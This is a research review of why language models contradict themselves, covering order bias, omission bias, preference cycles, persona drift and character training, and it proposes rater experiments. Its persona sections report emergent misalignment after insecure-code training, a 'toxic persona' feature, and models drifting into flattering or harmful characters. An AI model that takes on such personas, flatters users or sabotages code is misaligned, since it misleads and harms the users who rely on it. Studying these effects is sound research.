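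Moving the instructions adds nothing to the story, so it is better evidence of prompt dependence. However, its flip rate comes from a sample of 100 dilemmas with equal numbers of each verdict. That sample has a larger share of unstable cases than the full collection, in which the models blamed only the other party more than half the time. So we can't conclude from the table that moving the instructions matters three times as much as a remark about the weather.

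In one post, the narrator questioned a girlfriend's request for caffeinated tea because caffeine makes her anxious. Three of the four models blamed nobody. When the researchers replaced the closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here," three of the four blamed the narrator. The events were the same, but a reader could reasonably hold a lack of self-doubt against the narrator, so this flip isn't clearly a contradiction. Flips were most common where a model's verdict already varied between identical runs. This fits the earlier conjecture that wording matters most when little else favors either answer.

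With no instructions, the models blamed only the narrator in 9.2% of their replies, compared with 38.2% when they had to give a verdict first. This comparison is rough, because another model classified the free-form replies and about a fifth of them contained no verdict. But random errors would not consistently favor the person asking for advice. The models seem to support the user by default, a tendency that requiring a verdict partly suppresses.

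### "No" to both versions

Lee and colleagues also found errors that are mostly in one direction. They wrote 218 pairs of questions like those about the injured deer, where doing nothing leads to opposite outcomes in the two versions. A model that answered at random would say "no" to both questions in 25% of pairs and "yes" to both in another 25%. Gemma 3 12B said "no" to both in 55.0% of pairs and "yes" to both in only 0.9%.

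Lee and colleagues compared two model sizes in three families, and in each family the larger model answered "no" to both less often. The rate was 49.1% for Llama 3.1 8B and 11.0% for the 70B version. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest rate, 6.3%, but it answered "yes" to both in 22.7% of pairs, so it contradicted itself more often than the larger Llama.

These rates apply to unusually hard cases. Lee and colleagues had a language model answer every question as a follower of each of five moral philosophies, and kept only the scenarios where at least two of the philosophies consistently favored opposite outcomes. Models said "no" to both about 12% of the time on average on the scenarios they discarded, compared with 30% on the ones they kept.

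Asking models to state the relevant moral principle before answering reduced the average rate of double "no" answers, as did asking them to reason step by step. If those answers reflected a principled reluctance to intervene, stating the principle should not have made much difference. Asking for a tentative answer and then for arguments against it increased the rate. Lee and colleagues suggest that models lean toward inaction when they are uncertain and then rationalize it if they have to answer too soon. That is plausible, though some of the drop in double "no" answers was only a shift toward saying "yes" to both.

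### A cycle made by the order of the options

Suppose a model always picks the first option it reads. If you ask "A or B?", "B or C?" and "C or A?", it picks A, then B, then C. Recorded as preferences, these answers form a cycle, even though the model has no preferences among the three. If the last question is "A or C?" instead, the same habit produces a consistent ranking of A over B over C, which is equally false. Asking each question in both orders reveals the problem, because every option then wins once against each of the others.

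The same habit may have inflated the scores in an early study. *Measuring the Inconsistency of Large Language Models in Preferential Ranking* (Zhao, Wang and Peng, 2024) had five models compare possible answers to exam questions in pairs, presented in both orders, and scored transitivity separately for each order. A 2024 version of GPT-4o picked the same answer in both orders for only 67.1% of pairs, yet its transitivity score was about 89%. Within each order, the options always appeared in the same sequence, so a model that always picked the first one would have scored 100%.

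Buchanan and Foster show how to remove this kind of bias. Let Δu be the log-odds that the model chooses the option labelled A over the one labelled B, and let Δu′ be the same quantity after the two options swap labels. The corrected preference is

$$\Delta z = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\Delta u - \Delta u'\right)$$

If Δu is 2 when portfolio X is labeled A, and Δu′ is 1 when portfolio Y is labeled A, the model picks A 88% of the time in the first case and 73% in the second. Its usual choice therefore changes from X to Y when the order is swapped. The corrected value is 0.5, so the model slightly prefers X and would choose it 62% of the time without the bias. The remaining 1.5 of Δu is the bias toward whichever option is labeled A.

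When both options were the same portfolio, nine of the twelve models scored below 0.1 on an index where 1 means favoring neither label. A preference for one label is harmless when the portfolios are identical, but it can decide a choice between two different options that the model values almost equally.

Order bias can also look like a moral view. Oh and Demberg noticed that an earlier study of self-driving car dilemmas had not split the types of people evenly between "Case 1" and "Case 2". If choosing Case 2 saves the younger group in 70% of the dilemmas, a model that always answers "Case 2" will seem to favor the young. When Oh and Demberg changed the labels to "(A)" and "(B)", Llama 2 7B almost always chose "(B)" or gave no valid answer, and nearly all its apparent preferences reversed. After balancing the data, they found that some models chose at random on several moral questions.

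Researchers disagree about whether models favor an option because of its position or its label, according to *GYROval* (2026). The direction of the bias also varies by model. *SCOPE* (2025) reports that, on questions with four options, ChatGPT and Llama models most often chose the first option, while Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro preferred the last.

### What triggers a contradiction and what causes it

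Some of the incoherence reported in these studies comes only from how the researchers interpreted the answers. Under Mikaelson and colleagues' criteria, a model that always takes three points has no coherent preference, even though its answers don't conflict. Better scoring would remove this kind of incoherence without changing the model.

Changes in format do not explain all the contradictions. Chawla and colleagues found inconsistencies within a single wording and order that one noisy ranking could not explain. Buchanan and Foster found occasional cycles after correcting for order. One of the models with cycles was Qwen 3 8B, whose preferences they read directly from the model, so random variation between answers cannot explain its cycles.

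Where the format does change a model's answers, it may only trigger a tendency the model already has. If one model favors the first option and another favors the last, the order of the options can't be the full explanation. The models must differ in their training or design. Post-training seems to have created the bias toward "no" that Cheung and colleagues found, since the pretrained Llama 3.1 lacked it, and the wording then triggered the contradictions.

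Other biases may have a different origin. Language models can favor an option that did well compared with its alternatives over one that paid more. For instance, a model might choose an option that earned $2 when its alternative earned $1 over one that earned $3 when its alternative earned $4. *Relative Value Encoding in Large Language Models* reports preliminary evidence of this bias in models without fine-tuning or human feedback. In earlier work, asking models to estimate the expected payoffs before choosing nearly eliminated the bias, but this doesn't explain how they acquired it.

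Human feedback could teach some of these tendencies without any disagreement between raters. Dolan notes that omission bias is common in people. Suppose one rater always approves of letting scheduled surgery go ahead but always disapproves of arranging the same surgery when none is scheduled. A model that learns these verdicts from that rater alone will give opposite advice depending on whether the surgery is already scheduled. Raters' answers can also change with the wording of a request, so they could teach other framing effects in the same way.

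This explanation works less well for the bias toward "no", which people hardly show. Raters might still reward cautious answers from a chatbot, but that would be a bias they share. 404 Media quotes the researchers' warning that the intuitions of laypeople and developers "can be a bad guide to moral AI".

Raters are also unlikely to pass on their own order bias directly. People sometimes favor whichever answer they see first, but the standard training record doesn't include the order the rater saw them in. If that order is random, the bias acts like other rater noise. A model's tendency to choose option A more likely comes from its pretraining text, its fine-tuning examples or some other part of its training. Unlike the order of the answers, the wording of a request is part of the training record, so a reward model can learn that raters respond differently to different wordings.

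## Could rater disagreement make a model's persona unstable?

A shift in persona can affect every answer for the rest of a conversation, while the wording of a question can change one answer.

Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ContextEcho*, looked for such shifts in real work. Volunteers gave them records of 57 long sessions with the coding assistants Claude Code and Codex CLI. The researchers gave a model the record of a session up to some point, then asked an unrelated question, such as "What's your favorite programming language?" For comparison, they asked the same question after meaningless filler text of equal length. In one example, a model said it had no preferences after the filler but chose Python after the coding session.

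Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the replies from 0 to 3 for how closely they matched a standard assistant's manner. On five questions about the model as a programmer, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.30 lower after one long session than after filler. The shift appeared early instead of building up, and unrelated sessions caused a shift of about the same size. But the measured size depends on the judge. Over all 57 sessions, Sonnet 4.6 found an average fall of 0.165, while among the averages from five judges, some showed a fall and others a rise. Most of the 23 models were also reading a record of Claude's work, so they may have been copying Claude's way of talking.

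A short reminder brought nearly all the models close to the top score, but it included the words "You don't have aesthetic preferences", which more or less answers the question about programming languages.

Traits can also change with the situation a prompt describes. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *PTCBENCH*, gave four models a standard personality questionnaire, then repeated it after telling them, for example, that they were in a bar or had just lost a job. Scores under neutral conditions hardly varied, but the bar prompt raised some of Claude Sonnet 4's scores by more than seven points on a scale that goes up to 60. This may not be instability, since people imagining themselves in a bar might also describe themselves as more outgoing. A more telling result is that GPT-4o-mini's conscientiousness typically fell by about two points when the researchers questioned it directly, but by nearly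 20 in several settings when it ran inside AutoGen, a program for building AI agents. The model's training was the same in both cases, so the software and its instructions probably account for most of the difference.

Models answer more consistently across conversations when they are assigned a persona. In *Stable Personas* (2026), models played people with different levels of ADHD symptoms, and only about 7% of the variation in their answers came from differences between repeated conversations. Without an assigned persona, their answers were less stable. But a persona that is consistent across conversations can still shift within one. *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026) reports that simulated patients' symptom scores rose over nine neutral exchanges in four of five models.

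*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) explains that a persona may become unstable because the description of it at the start of a conversation loses influence as the conversation grows. This proposed mechanism involves neither raters nor the people who wrote the training text, but it can't explain every case. Lu and colleagues gave their models no such description, and the models still drifted.

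### Many characters from one body of text

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) gave an early statement of the pretraining account in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*. A model learns from novels, interviews and articles how different kinds of characters talk. In a conversation it produces replies that fit a range of characters rather than committing to one, and the range narrows as the conversation goes on. They compare this to a game of 20 questions. If you ask a chatbot to think of an object, it normally doesn't choose one. When you give up and ask for the answer, it names something that fits its earlier replies, and if you regenerate that answer, it may name something else that fits equally well.

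Shanahan and colleagues were mainly describing base models. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) extend the idea to post-training, which they argue refines one of these characters, the Assistant. They treat each training example as evidence about the Assistant's character. This would explain why a model that learns to write insecure code may also express a wish to harm people, since someone who sabotages code is more likely to be malicious in general. The effect disappears when the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang et al. (2026) found a "toxic persona" feature in a model's internal activity that strongly controls this kind of misbehavior.

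A simple mathematical version treats the conversation as evidence too. If P(c) is the probability of character c at the start and h is the conversation so far, then

$$P(c \mid h) = \frac{P(c)\,P(h \mid c)}{\sum_{c'} P(c')\,P(h \mid c')}$$

Suppose post-training leaves a 95% chance of a professional assistant and a 5% chance of a devoted companion, and each exchange with a lonely user is three times as likely to appear in text about a companion as in text about an assistant. After three exchanges, the probability of the companion rises to 59%. If that probability had started at 0.1%, it would be 2.6% after three exchanges and would pass 50% after seven. How easily a model drifts would therefore depend on how firmly post-training had settled on one character, and raters might affect that.

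### The Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues looked for the Assistant persona in the internal activity of three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, and averaged its activity over the replies for each role. The main direction in which the roles differed was similar in all three models, and ran from characters such as bards and ghosts to roles such as reviewers and consultants. The models' ordinary replies were close to the consultants' end. Lu and colleagues defined the *Assistant Axis* as the average activity for ordinary replies minus the average for the roles.

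Part of this direction seems to come from pretraining. When the researchers pushed two base models toward its Assistant end, the models more often completed "My job is to" as a therapist or consultant might, and less often described a religious purpose. But they had extracted the direction from post-trained versions of the models, so the result shows that base models already link it to helpful people, not that they already contain the Assistant as an AI.

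They then had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. Coding and writing tasks kept the three models near the Assistant end, while emotional problems and questions about AI consciousness moved them away from it. The user's latest message predicted 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it had moved from the previous reply. Drift may therefore be more a response to the user's latest message than a steady slide, although that message also depends on the conversation so far. Drift can also reverse. After Qwen had played a broker in insider information, several practical questions brought it back to its usual range, and it then refused a harmful request in half of its attempts.

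Coding kept models in character in Lu and colleagues' study but not in *ContextEcho*. This is probably because Lu and colleagues recorded activity while models answered coding questions, whereas Ding and colleagues asked personal questions after the coding had stopped.

To stabilize the models, Lu and colleagues set a minimum for how far their activity could fall along the axis:

$$h \leftarrow h - v\,\min(\langle h,v\rangle-\tau,\ 0)$$

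Here h is the activity at one layer of the network, v is the axis, ⟨h, v⟩ is the position along it and τ is the minimum position. Suppose v has length 1 and the minimum is 5. If the position is 2, the correction adds three units in the direction of the Assistant. If the position is 6, the correction changes nothing.

On prompts that told Qwen and Llama to play harmful characters, this correction cut harmful replies by nearly 60% without lowering scores on four ability tests. The researchers chose the settings using these same kinds of tests, so the figure may be somewhat high. They also replayed the conversation in which Qwen had called a user a "pioneer", and with the correction Qwen hedged appropriately. They conclude that post-training "only loosely tethers" a model to the Assistant. The correction doesn't show why the link is weak, because it is applied to a finished model and works whatever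 the cause.

### How raters could leave the character vague

One possible cause of an unstable persona is that raters reward different manners. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that people may want caution on dangerous subjects but dislike it in casual conversation. If half the raters reward a warm friend and half reward a reserved expert, preference training would leave the starting model's mixture of the two in place, as it would with any even split. Huang and colleagues point out that DPO treats disputed pairs the same as unanimous ones. If the two groups rated different subjects, the model could learn a different character for each subject.

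Raters may also fail to notice when a model breaks character. In *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (2025), people judged whether simulated characters were consistent. They agreed about 69% of the time, barely more than chance would produce given how often they used each label (Fleiss' kappa of 0.063, where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement). If raters can't agree on what is out of character, their feedback can do little to keep a model in character.

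This argument has two gaps. First, someone who compares two answers judges one reply at a time, so even a single rater with firm tastes might never penalize the difference between a model's first reply and its tenth. Second, a vague persona can still be stable, since a model could settle halfway between the friend and the expert and stay there.

Conflicting lessons in training might directly cause a model to contradict itself. Marks and colleagues report that Claude Haiku 4.5, when asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, worked out that this was correct, answered "No" and then corrected itself. They suspect that the model had learned both that the Assistant says "no" to simple arithmetic questions and that the Assistant is knowledgeable. Raters with different standards could teach a model such conflicting lessons, but so could a single developer's training data.

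### Which characters appear, and when

The two accounts make different predictions.

| | Pretraining account | Rater account |
|---|---|---|
| When a model drifts | When the conversation resembles text in which someone other than an assistant would be speaking | When it reaches subjects on which raters rewarded different manners |
| Which characters appear | Characters from books and websites, including some that no rater would reward | Versions of the assistant that some raters liked, such as a warmer or blunter one |
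| What would reduce drift | Making the desired character more prominent in pretraining | Consistently rewarding one character |

The timing of drift doesn't distinguish the two explanations very well. A conversation about grief is unlike ordinary assistant work, and AttuneBench showed that raters also often disagree about emotional conversations.

The characters that models take on are more informative. When told to act as an economist, Qwen normally said that Alibaba had developed it. After Lu and colleagues pushed it away from the Assistant end, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo, and stronger pushes made models speak in a mystical or theatrical way. Marks and colleagues mention that a Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer it was wearing a navy blue blazer. Raters are unlikely to have rewarded any of this, but books often describe where people were born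 and what they wear. However, an artificial push may bring out characters that rarely appear in ordinary use. Without a push, Qwen became a flattering companion, which raters might well have rewarded, but they would have done so because they share a liking for flattery, not because they disagree. A model that goes from having no preferences to preferring Python fits both accounts, since programmers often name a favorite language and raters could differ over whether a chatbot should.

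Pretraining alone may not explain why different models' replies drift differently over a conversation. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* reports that when copies of the same model debated for 20 turns, their replies moved toward a region particular to that model, and repeated debates ended in much the same region. The models presumably learned from a lot of the same web text, so post-training probably contributes to the differences, although developers also select their pretraining text differently.

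*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) found that models described their personalities more consistently after post-training. If disagreement among raters were the main source of instability, we might expect post-training to make personas less stable. The study gave personality questionnaires to six base models and the post-trained version of each, collecting 27 answers to every question under different instructions and amounts of randomness. After post-training, scores on the five main personality traits varied 40.0% less, and scores on self-regulation varied 45.1% less. The comparison may exaggerate base models' instability, because they aren't trained to answer questionnaires. The post-trained models' self-descriptions were also poor predictors of behavior. Only about 24% of the links between their traits and their behavior were statistically significant, and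 just 52% of those were in the direction expected from research on people. Post-training may therefore stabilize a model's self-description more than its behavior, and both might have become more stable if the raters had agreed with each other.

### Training on one written character

Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, come closest to testing whether consistent feedback makes a persona more stable. They described 11 characters, such as sarcastic and loving, using about ten first-person statements for each. For DPO, a larger model wrote the winning answers by following a character's description, and the model in training wrote the losing answers without seeing the description. All the pairs used to train a model therefore favored the same character, and no human raters compared the answers. The trained model then wrote 10,000 reflections on its own character,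 held 2,000 conversations with itself, and learned to imitate the results.

The researchers tried to make the models break character with instructions such as "ignore any role-play and respond naturally." A separate program then predicted from each reply which of the 11 characters the model was playing. On average, its predictions were more accurate for the trained models than for models that had only received the character's description as an instruction, or models whose internal activity the researchers had pushed toward the character.

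In another test, the original model wrote the first reply in its usual manner, and the trained model then responded to "Tell me more". The table shows how well the program recognized the intended character in the second reply. A score of 1 is perfect.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| DPO and self-generated text | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

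So models with consistent training mostly returned to their character even after a reply that didn't fit it. But the models in both rows had equally consistent preference data, so the improvement between the rows reflects the extra text rather than agreement among raters.

Maiya and colleagues set out to build a public method for shaping characters, so they compared it with other ways of producing the same characters and did not include a many-rater control. Such a control would train a model on the same prompts, with winning answers that favored different characters. Without it, the steadiness could come from the amount or kind of training rather than its consistency. Other public research doesn't fill the gap. RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training* describes the subject as largely unexplored in the open literature as of mid-2026, with most of the work taking place inside leading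 AI companies.

A steady character doesn't guarantee coherent values. One of the 11 characters is a sycophant who always agrees with the user. A model could play that part perfectly while endorsing opposite opinions in two conversations.

### Putting the character into pretraining

In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of changing the pretraining data. They had a model write short first-person comments on about 10% of the documents, in the voice of one character with a written set of principles. They then trained models with 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). One model was trained on the comments throughout pretraining, another only near the end, and a third not at all. All three then had the same supervised fine-tuning on 300,000 conversations written in the character's voice.

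The researchers tested the models on moral dilemmas about an AI's conduct, such as whether to report fabricated results in a trial of a life-saving drug. The model that had seen the comments throughout made the risky choice about 18 percentage points less often than the model that never saw them, and 19 points less often than the one that saw them late. It also ranked truthfulness and justice highest among 16 values, while the other two favored learning and creativity. In smaller models with less pretraining, the differences in risky choices were only about 2 and 4 points.

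Because the fine-tuning was identical, these differences point to pretraining. But the early comments helped on the dilemmas only when the fine-tuning examples matched the character, not when they used the original answers from existing datasets. Raters might therefore weaken the connection between the assistant and the character from pretraining by rewarding answers that don't fit the character. Minder and colleagues did not test this, since they used no preference training, and they say it is unknown whether the connection would survive reinforcement learning.

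Their conclusion that post-training cannot install values a model did not learn in pretraining seems too strong, given the character training results. The three models' rankings of about 150 traits had an average correlation of 0.44 before that training and 0.87 after training on the loving character, so post-training overrode much of the difference between the starting models. But the traits include manners such as formality as well as values, and it may be easier to make a model gentle than truthful.

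Minder and colleagues also measured most of the values from the probabilities that models gave to fixed answers, and did not study the models in long conversations. A model that chooses well in a dilemma about a drug trial might still take on the persona of a devoted companion during a long conversation with a lonely user.

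## Which experiments could tell the causes apart?

Raters who disagree, authors who disagree and a badly designed test can all make a model look incoherent. These causes should produce different results when researchers change one part of the training or the test and leave the rest alone. The table gives the expected results for each cause acting alone.

| Cause | In the base model | With different raters | With a different base model | With a different instrument | On factual questions |
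|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater disagreement | Little incoherence | More incoherence when raters disagree more | Little change | Little change | Little incoherence |
| Rater noise | Little incoherence | More when raters make more errors, less when several verdicts are combined | Little change | Little change | Some, if raters get facts wrong |
| Shared rater bias | Little incoherence | Little change, even with a single rater | Little change | More with wordings that sway people | Some, where wording sways people's answers |
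| Pretraining | Already present, on the same topics | Little change | Large change | Little change | Some, where texts conflict or say little |
| Instrument | Present in the same formats | Little change | Varies with each model's habits | Large change | Present in the same formats |

Changing the raters is the most useful of these tests, because it should have a large effect only if rater disagreement or rater noise causes the incoherence. Comparing a base model with its finished version is easier, but post-training also changes the model in many ways that don't come from the ratings.

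Factual questions can show that something other than disagreement among raters produces conflicting rankings. In Chawla and colleagues' results, DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked Denver both third and 41st, which no dispute about values explains. But disagreement among raters could still add contradictions on moral questions. To measure how many it adds, researchers would have to compare moral and factual pairs that are equally close for the model, since models contradict themselves more on close pairs of either kind.

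### Four sets of verdicts

The central experiment would train copies of one model on different verdicts about the same answers. Suppose seven people each compare the same 10,000 pairs of answers. Every copy would start from the same base model with the same supervised fine-tuning and train on one verdict per pair, so the prompts, answers and number of labels would be the same for all copies.

| Set | Verdict on each pair |
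|---|---|
| One rater | The same person's verdict throughout |
| Many raters | The verdict of one of the seven people, drawn at random for each pair |
| Majority | The verdict that at least four of the seven people gave |
| One rater with flips | One person's verdicts, with a fixed share reversed at random |

The experiment needs seven single-rater models, one for each person, because any one person could be unusually erratic or have unusual tastes. The single-rater and many-rater models then learn from the same people and differ only in whether those people's ratings are mixed.

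If the many-rater models contradict themselves more on average than the single-rater models, mixing raters makes models less coherent. The cause could still be conflicting labels in general, because mixed verdicts conflict more often than one person's, and random errors would also create conflicts. The set with flips contains one person's verdicts, with some reversed at random so that it has about as much conflict as the mixed set. If the many-rater models do worse than the models trained on flips, the pattern of the disagreement must matter. If the two do equally badly, any conflicting labels would probably have done the same damage. Comparing the models trained on flips with the ordinary single-rater models shows the effect of random error alone.

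The majority verdicts help distinguish two ways disagreement could cause incoherence. Voting removes minority opinions and most random errors, so it should reduce incoherence if conflicting labels are the cause. But voting preserves a Condorcet cycle and makes the labels follow it more consistently. With the 100 raters described earlier, 65% of mixed verdicts favor A over B, and voting raises that to 100%. If cycles come from combining different rankings, the majority models should have at least as many as the many-rater models.

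This experiment only works if each pair of options has its own prompt. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) ranks answers by Borda count when raters differ, so DPO training on several answers to one prompt should produce no cycles among them. The prompts must also include questions about values, because raters in existing datasets disagree mostly about length and format.

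### How many verdicts to flip

The right share of flips depends on how consistent the raters are. Let b be the rate at which two different people agree, and a the rate at which one person gives the same verdict when asked again. If f is the share of verdicts flipped, the two sets contain equal amounts of conflict when

$$(1-2f)^2 = \frac{2b-1}{2a-1}$$

If people agree with each other 73% of the time and with themselves 85% of the time, f is about 9.5%. But in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people repeated their own choices only 68% of the time. With that figure and 73% agreement between people, the formula has no solution, because a single rater's verdicts would already conflict more often than those in the mixed set.

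Asking each person the same question several times and keeping the most common verdict would reduce the noise. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* took an easier approach and tested its models only on pairs where people had called one answer "much better". That would be a mistake here because it would leave out close pairs, where models' choices are least consistent.

The flips also have to be spread evenly across the pairs. If the researchers instead adjusted them pair by pair, so that each answer won as often as it does among the seven raters, the flipped set and the mixed set would be statistically identical, because the training record doesn't include who gave each verdict. Disagreement can therefore affect the model differently from random error only if people dispute some pairs more than others or if certain people rate certain kinds of prompt. A second version of the mixed set, in which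 each person rates different topics, would test the second possibility.

Every set should have the same number of verdicts on each pair, because uneven numbers could spoil the comparison. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives an example with three answers and a model that has only one adjustable number. DPO put the answers in the wrong order when two of the pairs had 5 comparisons each and the third had 50, but not when every pair had 10. Different random flips could also spoil the comparison, so researchers should keep the flips the same whenever they compare training methods, as *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) does.

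Existing data can't easily supply the single-rater set. *RE-PO* (2025) points out that MultiPref, unlike most datasets, identifies its 227 raters. But MultiPref has four verdicts on each of about 10,000 pairs, which averages only about 176 verdicts per rater. A new rater who spent a minute on each of 10,000 pairs would need 167 hours, about a month of full-time work.

### What to measure

To measure cycles, researchers can ask about every pair of options in both orders, with new labels each time. To measure rewording reversals, they can ask each moral question in several wordings that raters agree have the same meaning. To measure persona drift, they should give every model the same scripted user messages and ask it the same questions about its values at the start and the end. A live or simulated user would respond to the model's replies, so the conversations would soon differ for reasons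 unrelated to the training.

Prompts can hide or imitate a trained persona, so it makes sense to test models with and without them. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *More Than Just Style*, used DPO to give small models a "thinking" or a "feeling" personality, then added prompts that asked for the opposite one. In one task, the models chose between two machines, one with a shorter track record than the other. The original Llama 3.2 3B picked the machine with the shorter record 74.3% of the time, and the "feeling" version 31.3%. When both received a "thinking" prompt, the figures were 78.6% and 66.3%. *More Than Just Style* concludes that opposing instructions don't readily override trained tendencies, but here the prompt reduced the gap from 43 percentage points to 12.

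The experiment also needs to compare each model's coherence before and after fine-tuning, because fine-tuning can cause incoherence whatever the labels are. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) reports that narrowly fine-tuned models contradict themselves when asked the same question repeatedly. A useful control would be a model trained on the same pairs with verdicts decided by a coin toss. If it also becomes less coherent, the training procedure probably causes some of the loss of coherence in the other models.

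Researchers should repeat all of this on a second base model, which would add a preference-training version of the cross-tuning experiment by Itzhak and colleagues. They should also use several instruments, including answers with and without written reasoning. Reasoning made most models more consistent on the ladder test, but Liu and colleagues found the opposite for judgments about summaries. Llama 3 8B's choices among five summaries contained no cycle 91.0% of the time without reasoning and 65.0% of the time with it. Liu and colleagues suggest that a model may apply a different standard each time it reasons about a pair. If one set of verdicts looks harmful with only one instrument, dividing the variation as Hung did would show how much of the effect depends on that instrument.

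### How many triads and how many models

Suppose the single-rater models have a cycle in 5% of triads and the many-rater models in 7%. The usual formula for the number of triads needed from each is

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Here the result is

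$$n = \frac{7.84\,(0.0475+0.0651)}{0.0004} \approx 2{,}200$$

so the experiment needs roughly 2,000 independent triads per set of verdicts. Liu and colleagues sampled up to 1,000 groups of summaries, which is enough to estimate one model's rate to within about three percentage points if the groups are independent. That is too coarse for a difference of two points.

Independent triads are hard to obtain because many triads share pairs of options. Fifty options form 19,600 triads but only 1,225 pairs, and each pair belongs to 48 triads, so one odd answer can create many cycles. At most 400 triads can be chosen so that no two share a pair, and even these share options. If the triads come in clusters of 20 and the results within a cluster have a correlation of 0.05, the required number of triads rises by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95, to about 4,300.

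Adding more triads also doesn't reduce the variation between training runs. Itzhak and colleagues' three versions of OLMo had very different scores for status quo bias although they differed only in random seed. Reliably detecting a difference of two percentage points in the cycle rate takes five or six runs per set of verdicts if the rate typically varies by one point between runs, and about 17 if it varies by two. Seven runs per set would be enough only in the first case, so a pilot study should measure this variation before anyone pays for 70,000 human verdicts.

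### Raters with known rankings

Simulated raters are a cheaper place to start than human raters. A program with a fixed ranking can produce any number of verdicts, with only the errors that researchers add. Researchers can also compare the trained model's rankings with the rankings that produced the verdicts, which is hard to do with people.

Buchanan and Foster did something like this with a single simulated rater. They fine-tuned an open model to choose between investments using a formula with a set tolerance for risk, and its choices closely matched the target. In *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026), supervised fine-tuning on coherent decisions reduced errors almost as much in new domains as in familiar ones, though models that reasoned first had more trouble with new kinds of payoff. These results suggest that training on one consistent rater can make a model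 more coherent. They don't show that inconsistent raters made it incoherent, since the same training might also reduce incoherence that has another cause.

The next step would be to combine simulated raters who have different rankings, such as the 100 raters whose majorities formed a Condorcet cycle. If a trained model reproduced their verdicts, researchers could then use Chawla and colleagues' mixture model to look for the three rankings, preferably with about 50 options instead of three. Two unrelated rankings of 50 options usually have a correlation between -0.28 and 0.28, so a much higher correlation between the recovered rankings and the raters' rankings would be good evidence that the trained model had kept them. The test should use no more than four rankings, because the method was reliable only up to four on simulated data.

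Even so, failing to find the rankings wouldn't rule out disagreement among raters as the cause. If training exaggerates small majorities, the model may follow the majority on all three pairs almost every time. No mixture of consistent rankings can produce a cycle that reliably, so the mixture model would fail to detect the raters' rankings even though they had caused the cycle.

Researchers should also check that their training method can teach a cycle. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* built a dataset for this from answers that already had separate scores for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. Three answers formed a cycle, with each beating the next on a different quality, and a fourth answer beat all three. Two preference models designed to represent cycles first learned to recognize the fourth answer. At that stage their accuracy was 75%, because they got the three pairs that included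 the fourth answer right and guessed on the other three. They then learned the cycle, except for a small version of one model, which never did. If a standard chat model can't learn a cycle from such clear examples, it is unlikely to have learned one from scattered human disagreements.

### Partial versions of the experiment

No published study appears to have trained models on all four sets of verdicts and then measured the models' coherence, but several have done part of this.

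Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ELSPR*, used an AI judge, Qwen2.5-Max, to compare answers by 14 models. They removed the verdicts that caused cycles and trained the smaller Qwen2.5 7B as a judge on the rest. They then tested it on answers by seven other models. The table shows the average share of answers that belonged to a cycle when the test questions came from the same source as the training questions.

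| Verdicts used for training | Answers that belonged to a cycle |
|---|---|
| None | 81.5% |
| All | 59.9% |
| About 80%, chosen at random | 60.1% |
| About 80%, without those that caused cycles | 46.7% |

These figures are far higher than the cycle rates for triads because a single cycle can include all seven answers to a question. Removing verdicts at random made no difference on average, so the benefit depended on which verdicts were removed. Training on contradictory labels can evidently make a judge's verdicts contradictory, even when all the labels come from a single rater.

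Order bias may explain part of the improvement, though. When Qwen2.5-Max changed its verdict after the two answers swapped places, Yu and colleagues counted the pair as a tie, and their filter always removed at least one of the two verdicts. The new judge may therefore have learned to be less sensitive to order, which would reduce the number of cycles by their measure. The random removal also changed the result on one set of questions by six percentage points, which shows how much single training runs can vary.

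Liu and colleagues' experiment covers part of the comparison between clean and flipped verdicts. Before they flipped any, 98.4% of groups of five summaries in the human data had no cycle, although many pairs had no verdict, which could have hidden cycles. Flipping 10% of the verdicts lowered this to 87.6%. The model trained on the flipped data was more consistent than its labels, reaching 91.9% on new summaries. Other studies flip verdicts without measuring coherence. *CompassDPO* (2026) flipped up to 30% and found that ordinary DPO became steadily worse at safety.

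Ali and colleagues come closest to comparing mixed verdicts with majority verdicts. They trained some models on the majority's rating of each answer and others on one person's rating, with different people rating different answers. Majority ratings reduced toxicity by 0.158, and single ratings reduced it by 0.146. Both methods leave about one rating per answer, so the amount of data was similar and voting itself made little difference. It is unknown whether the same holds for coherence.

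Results from Zhang and colleagues suggest that the differences will be smaller than the formulas predict. They trained some reward models on majority verdicts and others on every rater's verdict. Both kinds separated the answers in disputed pairs about as much as in pairs where raters agreed, although a model trained on every verdict should give similar scores to two answers that split raters evenly. Reward models may rely on general features such as length, which favor one answer even when raters are divided. This result weakens the earlier conjecture that split ratings leave a model with no clear preference and so let the wording determine its answer. The main experiment should therefore record the reward model's scores for disputed pairs as well as the finished model's choices.

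### Changing the pretraining text

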